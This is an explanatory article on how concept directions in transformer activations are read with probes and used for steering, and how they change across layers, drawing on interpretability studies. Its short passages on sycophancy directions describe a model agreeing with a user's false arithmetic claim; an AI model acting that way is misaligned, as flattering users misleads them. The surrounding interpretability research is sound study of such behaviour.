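# How concept directions change across the layers of a transformer, and where to intervene on them

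## What does it mean to read a concept direction, and to act on it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer revises the vector, and the model uses the final version to score every token that could come next. The vector's value at a particular layer is called the activation at that layer. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta used in many of this field's experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4096 numbers per token.

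Many concepts that people have names for correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. Activations on text with the concept lie further along the direction than activations on text without it. Researchers have reported such directions for truth, sentiment, refusal and agreement with the user. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) finds abundant evidence that some features are approximately linear, but judges the stronger claim that all or nearly all features are linear directions to be almost certainly false for transformers.

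An experimenter can use a direction of this kind to detect the concept, by measuring how far an activation lies along it, or to change what the model writes, by pushing the activation along it. One vector at one layer often won't work for both.

### The residual stream

Each layer keeps the vector it receives and adds something to it. With h(l) for the vector that enters layer l, and f for what the layer computes, the update is

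h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Each layer has its own f, which also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, though the short formula omits them. The running vector is usually called the residual stream, a name from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

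A layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) treats the two additions separately and distinguishes the vector that a module adds from the stream that results. This affects any claim that a concept "appears" at layer 15, because a detector applied to the stream also picks up what earlier layers added. Applying the detector to the addition instead isolates layer 15's own contribution.

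Suppose someone adds a vector u to the stream at layer 10. Later layers only add to the stream, so u remains in the final sum unless one of them writes something that cancels it. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons clear parts of the stream this way.) Every layer after the tenth also computes its f from a changed input. So u affects the output both directly, as a term in the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. The earlier u is added, the more layers contribute to the indirect effect.

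### Estimating a direction

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Braun's thesis computes one for short-sightedness from 250 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, but one ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun records the activation at that letter, at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, subtracts the patient activation from the impatient one, and averages the differences over all pairs. The result is a vector for short-sightedness at that layer and token position. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic at the end of a sentence to get a direction for sycophantic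 agreement, in which the model goes along with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one.

In a three-dimensional toy example, if the average activation is (3, 2, 1) with the concept and (0, −2, 1) without it, the difference in means is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Another way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both fit a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and the concept direction is the vector perpendicular to it (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025). On true and false statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for these two classifiers, reasonable accuracy for the difference in means, and weaker results for a small nonlinear network.

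The direction a linear classifier learns can differ from the difference in means, even with unlimited data. As Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*, this can happen when the examples also vary in another feature, unrelated to truth, whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. That variation adds noise to the score, and the classifier's direction tilts to reduce it. For example, if the difference in means is (1, 0) and the examples within each class have variance 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 across it, the best linear separator is proportional to (5, −4), about 39 degrees away from the difference in means. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives this direction. It separates the examples better, but Marks and Tegmark argue that the difference in means is the better guess at where the model represents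 truth.

Both methods need labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In notation slightly adapted from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), an encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where the function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is one feature. The corresponding row of W_enc detects the feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction it contributes to the activation. These two vectors need not be parallel. The dictionaries that Arad and colleagues used for Gemma 2, Google's open model, hold about 16,000 features per layer, and somebody still has to work out which of them, if any, matches the concept of interest.

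### Reading and steering in numbers

Reading a concept direction w means computing the score w·h, its dot product with the activation h. A direction used this way is called a probe. With w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the toy case and a new activation h = (1, 2, 5), the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2.2. The two class averages score 3.4 and −1.6, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.9. The new score is above that threshold, so the probe classifies the text as containing the concept. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the probe separates the two classes perfectly.

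Steering means replacing h with h + a·v, where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength. With v = (3, 4, 0) and a = 0.5, the activation (1, 2, 5) becomes (2.5, 4, 5), and the model continues its computation from this new activation. The probe score rises from 2.2 to 4.7. The score always changes by a times w·v, so this rise is no evidence that the model now behaves differently. Testing that requires looking at the output. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measure how far steering moves the gap between the logits, the raw scores, of the two possible answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues count how often the behaviour occurs in the model's replies.

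Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Braun adds the raw difference in means, usually with a = 1. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a vector of length 1 and multiply it by the length of the activation. A strong enough push along almost any direction will change the output somehow, and large multipliers degrade the text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tune each push until it changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, then compare how much each one moves the target behaviour.

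The logit lens reads an activation without using a concept direction. It treats the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, applying the last normalisation and then the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every vocabulary token. This is equivalent to setting all the remaining additions in the update formula to zero. The scores rank the tokens that the stream already favours at that depth. Applied to a steering vector or an SAE feature, the same operation lists the tokens it would promote if it went straight to the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the method brittle. In two of the models tested, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the activation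 through a learned correction for each layer.

### Three senses of "read" and "act"

The literature uses "read" and "act on" for what the experimenter does, for what parts of the model do, and for effects on the output, and switches between these uses without warning.

So far, we have defined reading in the experimenter's sense. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 shows that the activation contains the information and that a dot product can extract it. However, Belrose and colleagues note that probes can rely on features that don't affect the model's own performance.

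Elhage and colleagues describe parts of the model as reading and writing too. Each attention head and MLP reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by its input weights, and writes to the stream by adding its result back through its output weights. Multiplying one component's output weights by a later component's input weights shows how much of what the first writes reaches the second. If a component's input weights map a direction to zero, that component cannot respond to it, however accurately an outside probe can read it.

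Marks and Tegmark tested for this kind of use in LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by the words "This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and measured how far the model's preference moved from FALSE to TRUE. Three groups of activations affected the preference: some over the name of the city, some over the end of the statement and its full stop, and some at the very last token, where the unembedding already yields words like "true". The full-stop group affects the answer through later layers, because the model produces its answer at a later token and attention has to carry the information there.

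The remaining sense is the effect on output tokens, which Arad and colleagues measure for SAE features. Their input score takes the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and gives the fraction that are also among the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the best-ranked of those 20 tokens becomes. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it has no effect until the text breaks down into "school school school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it at a suitable strength produces fluent sentences about hair. Few features score high on both measures. However, the output score covers only words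 the logit lens predicts, so a feature that changes behaviour through later layers, and promotes other words, can score near zero and still be useful for steering.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of whether two directions agree is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so a steering vector and its double have a cosine similarity of 1, even though adding the double moves the activation twice as far.

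In many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinates so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is that random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 4096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. A cosine of 0.2 looks small on a plot, but it is nearly 13 times the typical size for random pairs.

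However, activations in a real model do not spread evenly in all directions. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two dimensions that dominate the variation from layer 4 onwards. Two concept directions that both have a component along one of these dimensions will have a cosine well above 0.016, even if the concepts are unrelated.

### Four comparisons that look alike

Papers report cosines between "directions" for at least four different purposes, and a number from one of them says little about the others.

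One purpose is to compare the same concept at two layers, such as the truth direction at layers 10 and 20. This comparison is relevant to whether a vector from one layer will work at another. Belrose and colleagues describe how the representation of a feature drifts across layers. Braun, summarising the work that introduced the averaging recipe, notes that a steering vector loses much of its effect when applied far from the layer it came from.

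A cosine profile gives the cosine between two concepts' directions at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured it for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and found a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and about 0.07 by layer 25. The profile cannot show whether either direction drifts between layers. If both directions turn by the same rotation from one layer to another, the cosine between them does not change, even though neither vector would still work at the other layer.

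A third kind of cosine compares a probe with a steering vector for the same concept at the same layer. In the two-dimensional example above, the separator (5, −4) and the difference in means (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.78. The two directions differ because of how the examples scatter. This difference matters in practice, since the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment was not the best steering vector.

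Each pair of prompts gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these, which can be computed even when they point in very different directions. Braun and colleagues measured how well the difference vectors agreed by taking the cosine of each one with the average, on 36 datasets about the behaviour of AI assistants. Steering worked better where the vectors agreed. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, many of them were scattered or even perpendicular to the average. Across all datasets, steering pushed about a third of test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent in individual datasets.

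In the same experiments, the direction depended on the type of prompt used to elicit it. When the type stayed the same, a fresh sample of 200 to 500 examples gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt, with or without instructions or worked examples, had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered the model about equally well. A low cosine between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they affect the model differently.

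## What are early, middle and late layers thought to do?

All the layers of a transformer have the same design, but they do different work after training. Early layers are usually thought to combine tokens into words, middle layers to build abstract features such as sentiment or truth, and late layers to turn these features into a prediction of the next token. If so, a direction from layer 5 and a direction from layer 25 could separate the same two sets of prompts equally well but have very different effects when added to the residual stream. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often compare layers across models by normalised depth, the layer number divided by the number of the last layer.

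### How the staged picture arose

Researchers linked depth to abstraction before they divided layers into stages. Arad and colleagues trace the observation to work from 2019 onwards, which found grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in early layers and meaning in later ones. The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post, let researchers see how a model's next-token prediction changes from layer to layer. In the GPT model the post examined, the intermediate layers gave guesses that made intuitive sense. Belrose and colleagues later found that such guesses converge smoothly on the final output, with each successive layer predicting the text a little better. However, the depth at which a prediction seems to appear depends on the lens. On one passage, the plain logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced interpretable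 predictions from earlier layers.

Smooth convergence suggests that every layer does a little more of the same job, a view called iterative inference. Other researchers had found components with narrow, specialised jobs, such as attention heads that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tries to fit both findings into one account, in which the layers refine the vector gradually but in four stages.

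In their main test, they deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining the model. To delete a layer, they left the residual stream unchanged at that layer, which is the same as setting its f to zero in the update formula. To swap two layers, they ran the later one first. They did both at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which had 12 to 48 layers.

Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones left the models with 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and most of the damage came from changes to the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same to some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting.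 If two neighbouring layers can run in either order, neither can depend much on the other's output. This suggests that a concept rarely forms at a single middle layer, and that several layers each contribute part of it.

### The four stages

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization. Early attention heads attend mostly to the tokens just before the current one, while heads in deeper layers spread their attention more widely. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the first pieces of a long word, such as "shenanigans", to its last piece. A concept direction from these early layers may therefore depend heavily on particular words and their neighbours.

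In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds up meaning that depends on context. Lad and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave nearly flat predictions, which they take as a sign that the model has the features but has not yet used them to choose a token. The logit lens works badly on the middle layers of some models, so it could account for part of that flatness.

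From about the midpoint, the logit-lens predictions grow steadily more confident. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons contribute to the same prediction. They multiply each neuron's output weights by the unembedding to find "prediction neurons", each of which strongly promotes a small set of tokens. These neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the model. To test the ensemble idea, they trained probes to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

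Near the end of the model, "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of small sets of tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues think these neurons remove features the model no longer needs, and call this last stage residual sharpening. As evidence, they report that the final prediction became more confident when they ran a block of five layers from the later half of the model twice. Repeating an earlier block had less of this effect.

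### SAE features by depth

The input and output scores for SAE features test the idea that layers work in stages, using interventions as well as correlations. A feature has a high input score if it activates on the tokens that the logit lens associates with it, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model more likely to output those tokens.

In the output score, Arad and colleagues also weight the probability of the best-placed token by its rank. With r for the rank, p for the probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

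P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(feature amplified) − P(feature left alone)

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the rank factor is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top. The output score is then roughly the probability that the amplified feature gives to its best word. Amplifying a feature means adding ten times the largest activation that any feature has at that point.

One study scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Features in between scored low on both. They may do intermediate work that neither score measures.

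Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how many of the feature's 20 words appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with output scores of at least 0.9. Depth explains only part of this gain, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 without selection, and selecting among them by output score again raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. However, the output score and the count of words both rely on the same logit-lens tokens, so they would agree somewhat anyway.

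AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent check, because it uses another language model to grade whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Its creators had found SAE features poor for steering. Arad and colleagues reran the test on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with these results:

| SAE features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
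|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline gain of two to three times compares the last row with the first. Compared with the paper's own rerun, selection improved the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The selected features also beat AxBench's difference-in-means vectors, which scored 0.322 and 0.158. However, the averages after selection cover only the concepts whose feature passed the threshold. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

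The selected features worked better for steering at layer 20, about halfway through this model, than at layer 31, even though output scores rise with depth. High-scoring features are rarer in the middle layers, but the ones that exist can steer well.

### From changing the question to changing the answer

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared two places to intervene on the same computation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B month-arithmetic prompts of the form "Two months from May is", covering every combination of twelve months and twelve intervals. Llama answered 95 per cent correctly, Mistral 85 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent.

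At each layer, Haim and McNamee built two kinds of steering vector, both differences in means. The first is meant to change the question. To turn May into August, they subtracted the average activation at the token "May" from the average at the token "August" and added the result to the residual stream at the month in the prompt. The second is meant to change the answer. It is the difference between the average last-token activations for prompts that the model answers with one month and for prompts that it answers with another, and they added it at the last token, from which the model produces its reply. They measured success by how far each vector moved the gap between the logits of the new answer and the old answer.

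The question vectors had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the answer vectors in the last third. Vectors that changed the interval instead of the month also worked in the early layers, so the early effect does not depend on the question and answer both being months. Haim and McNamee describe the change as a sharp transition from processing context to forming a prediction.

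However, the two interventions differ in token position as well as in content. Attention has to carry the month to the last token before the model can answer. After that, editing the original month token no longer affects the answer, however later layers represent the month. The transition therefore shows which token holds the relevant information at each depth, and part of the transition would appear even if the directions never changed.

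The paper's geometric measurements bear more directly on the directions. One of them is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. With λ for the variance along each principal direction, it is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For variances of 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is (4 + 4 + 0)² / (4² + 4² + 0²) = 64/32 = 2, which matches the two directions along which the activations vary equally. Haim and McNamee computed the ratio at the full stop ending each of a thousand different sequences of Wikipedia text. Because the token is always the same, any variation comes from context. The ratio rose and then fell in the early layers, then stayed fairly stable. This pattern comes from training, since untrained models showed a different one.

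The same paper also tested whether tokens with similar activations lead to similar predictions. In the early layers, the angle between two different tokens' activations was unrelated to the difference between their predictions. A positive correlation appeared in the late phase, at about the depth where the answer vectors begin to work. Straight-line distance had no stable relation to the predictions at any depth, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. So a small angle between two activations is evidence of similar predictions only in the later layers.

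A last experiment on the calendar sums changed only the direction of an activation and kept its length. This still changed the answer at the last token in the late phase, but it failed at the question tokens in every layer. Changing only the length failed everywhere. Direction matters so much at the end because it determines how the unembedding ranks the tokens. Doubling the length of the final vector turns logits of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, which makes the model more confident but keeps the tokens in the same order. These models also normalise the stream before each module and before the unembedding, so an activation's length mostly determines its weight relative to what later layers add.

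Haim and McNamee conclude that only late-layer angles support selective control of the prediction. That seems too strong, because adding their question vectors in early layers changed the answer. The direction-only test is a much cruder change than adding a vector, because it replaces the token's whole direction with an average one and discards whatever else the token carried. They also note that they intervened on a single class of tasks.

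### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) followed 171 emotions, which are more abstract concepts than month names, through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one vector per emotion. They then removed from these vectors the directions that account for half the variance in the activations on emotionally neutral text.

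The early-middle layers have been described as "sensory" layers and the middle-late layers as "action" layers. The earliest layers mostly represent the emotional tone of the current word, regardless of its context. Later layers combine the word with its context and represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write.

In one pair of prompts, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or a dangerous 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the score for "terrified" is higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference peaks at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. In another pair, a marriage is going either badly or well, and both prompts continue with the same words about an anniversary party. Over those shared words, the two prompts hardly differ in the early layers,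 but the score for "happy" still differs in the late layers.

Negation follows the same pattern. At the emotion word itself, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion give similar positive scores in early layers, and the score for the negated version drops to near zero by the late layers. But the depth at which the model resolves the negation depends on the token. Early layers already distinguish the two versions at the end of the user's sentence, while only later layers do at the colon.

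These are all probe readings. To test for effects on behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. They steered across a band of middle layers, at the tokens that name the activity. A "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the probe reading had predicted preferences. So the middle layers were a good place to change this behaviour, although the researchers took most of their readings from a layer two thirds of the way up. Haim and McNamee's results would suggest this, since the activity tokens are part of the question.

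What activates the emotion vectors shifts across layers from the words at hand to their meaning in context, but the vectors' arrangement relative to one another changes much less. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors at 14 layers and found that these cosines stayed similar from the early-middle to the late layers. Joy lies close to excitement and away from sadness at all these depths.

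### Do the boundaries hold across models and concepts?

The studies agree fairly well on the order of events but less well on the depths. In Lad and colleagues' experiments, confidence in the next token starts to grow at about 50 per cent of depth. In the Gemma models Arad and colleagues studied, high output scores are typical only from 66 per cent, and the answer vectors for months take over at about the same point. These numbers can all be right, because a few neurons that promote particular tokens could appear long before such neurons dominate the output. Lad and colleagues call the stage boundaries approximate and say that one layer may belong to several stages at once.

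Models differ too. Microsoft's best-performing Phi models have five to eight times the density of prediction and suppression neurons found in GPT-2, and their predictions converge more steeply than those of the older Phi-1. Except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models in the deletion, SAE and calendar experiments have at most about 9 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to much larger models.

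Which layers matter depends on the task, even for closely related concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for emotion at the last token gain no significant accuracy after layer 10 in several families of open models, and infers that the emotion is largely determined by then. In contrast, Lad and colleagues' probe for word sense got worse after the middle layers, and some differences in emotion emerged only in the late layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A flat accuracy curve is also weak evidence that later layers do little, because they can change how the model uses the emotion without making it easier to detect.

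All the stages are averages over many tokens and features, and Lad and colleagues warn that individual tokens may deviate from them. Individual features deviate too. At layer 3 of the smaller Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found a feature for forms of the verb "have" with an input score of 0.91 and an output score of 0.126, which is high enough to pass the threshold they used on AxBench. Steering with it made the model write "been". At layer 18, a feature whose top word is "contact" has high scores on both measures, and steering with it produced text about "lenses". Both features promote words that tend to follow the ones they detect. Searching only the last third of the model would have missed the layer 3 feature.

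## Why does the direction for one concept change from layer to layer?

Activations on true and false statements may differ along one direction at layer 10 and a very different one at layer 25. The direction changes partly because each layer responds to the direction it receives and adds its response to the residual stream, and partly because the layers compute new information about the concept. Adding a vector to the stream triggers only the responses, while a direction measured from examples also contains the new information.

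### What happens to an added vector

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to the activation h that enters a layer. The layer's output becomes h + v + f(h + v). If v is small, f(h + v) is close to f(h) + Jv. Here J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each number in f's output changes with each number in its input. Subtracting the normal output, h + f(h), leaves the change that v has caused:

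v + Jv = (I + J)v

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which passes v on unchanged, and Jv is the layer's response. The response's effect on v depends on the direction of Jv. In this table, u is a vector perpendicular to v and equal to it in length.

| The layer's response Jv | v leaves the layer as | Effect on v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | None |
| 0.5v | 1.5v | Amplified, with no change of direction |
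| −v | 0 | Erased |
| 0.3u | v + 0.3u | Turned by about 17 degrees |

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear parts of the stream. For those heads and neurons, Jv would be close to −v.

Over several layers the matrices multiply, so a vector v added at layer 10 reaches layer 13 as (I + J₁₂)(I + J₁₁)(I + J₁₀)v. Each J depends on the activation where it is computed, so the same v can turn in different directions in different sentences. The formula leaves out the part of v's effect that attention carries to later tokens.

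Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this approximation becomes exact only as v shrinks to zero, and that its useful range is narrower where f curves sharply. A steering vector long enough to change behaviour may be outside that range.

### What a measured direction picks up

Let d(l) be the difference in means for a concept at layer l. Because each layer adds to the stream, the difference in means at the next layer is

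d(l+1) = d(l) + w(l)

where w(l) is the average of what the layer adds on examples with the concept, minus the average of what it adds on examples without it. This equation is exact. Part of w(l) is the layer's response to d(l) itself, roughly Jd(l). The remainder, n(l), is what the layer newly writes about the concept:

d(l+1) ≈ (I + J)d(l) + n(l)

Attention is one source of n(l). At the word "happy", it can bring in information from an earlier "not". The layer can also compute a distinction that was missing from the difference in means. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each 0 or 1, and the concept is that they match. The matching examples are split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the others equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero. A neuron that fires only when both numbers are 1 will fire on half of the matching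 examples and none of the others. After that layer, the difference in means is no longer zero, and it points in the direction that the neuron adds to the activation.

Small additions of this kind build up. Suppose that every layer writes something new about the concept, 0.3 times as long as the current direction and perpendicular to everything that came before. If the direction starts with length 1, its length at the next layer is √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044, and the cosine between the two is 1/1.044, or 0.96. After k layers the length is 1.09^(k/2), and the cosine with the starting direction is

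cos = 1 / 1.09^(k/2)

This gives 0.81 for layers 5 apart, 0.65 for 10, 0.52 for 15 and 0.27 for 30. Someone who compared only neighbouring layers would think the direction was almost constant.

After 15 layers, the measured direction in this example has length 1.91, but it still has a component of length 1 along the original direction because no layer removes it. A probe from the starting layer would therefore find the same gap between the two class averages as before. It would classify worse only if the activations also became more spread out along that direction.

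The cosine between the directions at two distant layers has to be measured directly, because the cosines between neighbouring layers do not determine it. A cosine of 0.96 between neighbours can lead to different results over longer distances. If every second layer removed what the layer before it had written, directions two layers apart would have a cosine of 1. If every layer turned the direction the same way in the same plane, it would be perpendicular to the original after five or six layers.

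### Do early steering vectors turn into later ones?

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) followed added vectors through a real model. They started each vector at zero and trained it by reinforcement learning to make the model solve more mathematics problems, rather than computing it as a difference in means. Each training run used a vector at a single layer and left the model's own weights fixed.

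The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Without a vector, the model averaged 14.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. A single vector at any one layer from 0 to 22 raised the average to between 35 and 40 per cent, while retraining the whole model raised it to 43.8 per cent.

Early vectors do not turn into the later layers' vectors as they pass through the network, though that would have explained why the scores are so similar. Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without each vector and measured the difference in activations at every later layer. They then took the cosine between that difference and the vector they had trained at the later layer. For the layer 14 vector, the cosine was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.18 at layer 18 and 0.05 at layer 25.

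The shift also became less uniform across tokens, as expected if J depends on the activation. One layer after the injection, the shifts at individual tokens had an average cosine of at least 0.8 with the mean shift. For the layer 0 vector, this average fell to 0.31 by layer 25 and then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts differed most across tokens in the middle layers and became more similar again later.

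Perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones. Neither new vector worked as well as the original, and the researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. But the test covers only two layers and compares vectors only within the same layer. A better test would be to add an early vector's shift at a later layer as a steering vector.

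They found signs of more agreement when they compared the vectors' effects at the end of the network. For each vector, they averaged the shift it causes in the final activation. The average shifts for vectors trained at layers 0 to 26 all had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, and formed two clusters, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The vector trained at layer 27, the last layer, caused an average shift with a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest.

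Two vectors can therefore look unrelated halfway through the model and still affect the output in similar ways. When the layer 7 vector's shift reaches layer 20, it has a cosine of 0.06 with the vector trained there, yet the changes the two cause in the final activation have a cosine of 0.75 or more. The layers after layer 20 must write something similar in response to both. Some of the similarity might also come from a few dimensions that dominate the final activations, as Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia, in which case it would be weaker evidence about mathematics.

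The last-layer vector is different because no later layer processes it. It mainly promotes the word "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The layer 26 vector, which still has one layer to act through, reached 36.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.4 per cent for the last-layer vector. When the researchers added the layer 26 vector after that remaining layer instead of before it, most of its advantage disappeared, so the same vector had a different effect one layer later.

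Normalisation can also weaken a vector. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21 per cent, far below the vectors at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at points between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25 and traced the problem to the normalisation that layer 25 applies to its input. A vector inserted just after this normalisation worked about as well as the layer 25 vector.

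### Moving a late vector to an earlier layer

A vector from a late layer may still work when added at an earlier one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied cases where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They used question sets where the right answer in the document was replaced with a different one, and kept the questions where the model ignored the replacement. Steering succeeded if the model switched to the document's answer.

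To find the SAE features that matter most, they amplified one candidate feature at a time and recorded which others became more active. They counted a feature as key if amplifying many of the others made it more active. Steering with eight key features from several layers of Gemma-2-9B made the model follow the document on 79 per cent of questions in one set and 76 per cent in the other, up from 1 and 3 per cent.

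Zhang and colleagues took one key feature in layer 28 and searched each of the other layers for the feature whose steering vector had the highest cosine with that feature's steering vector. Nearby layers had very similar features, which also steered well. Both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. Picking the best match out of 131,000 features inflates the cosine only slightly, because the best of that many random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

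The researchers then added the layer 28 vector itself to earlier layers, and it steered about as strongly as it did at layer 28. The formula (I + J)v suggests that this may be because the residual connection carries the vector to layer 28, where later parts of the model can use it, even if the layers in between hardly respond to it. Zhang and colleagues think the similar features in nearby layers also work by adding the key feature's pattern directly to the stream. More distant features seem to activate the key feature through further computation. One strong feature from layer 24 lowered attention to the correct answer in many heads of the next layer, but raised it in most heads of a later one.

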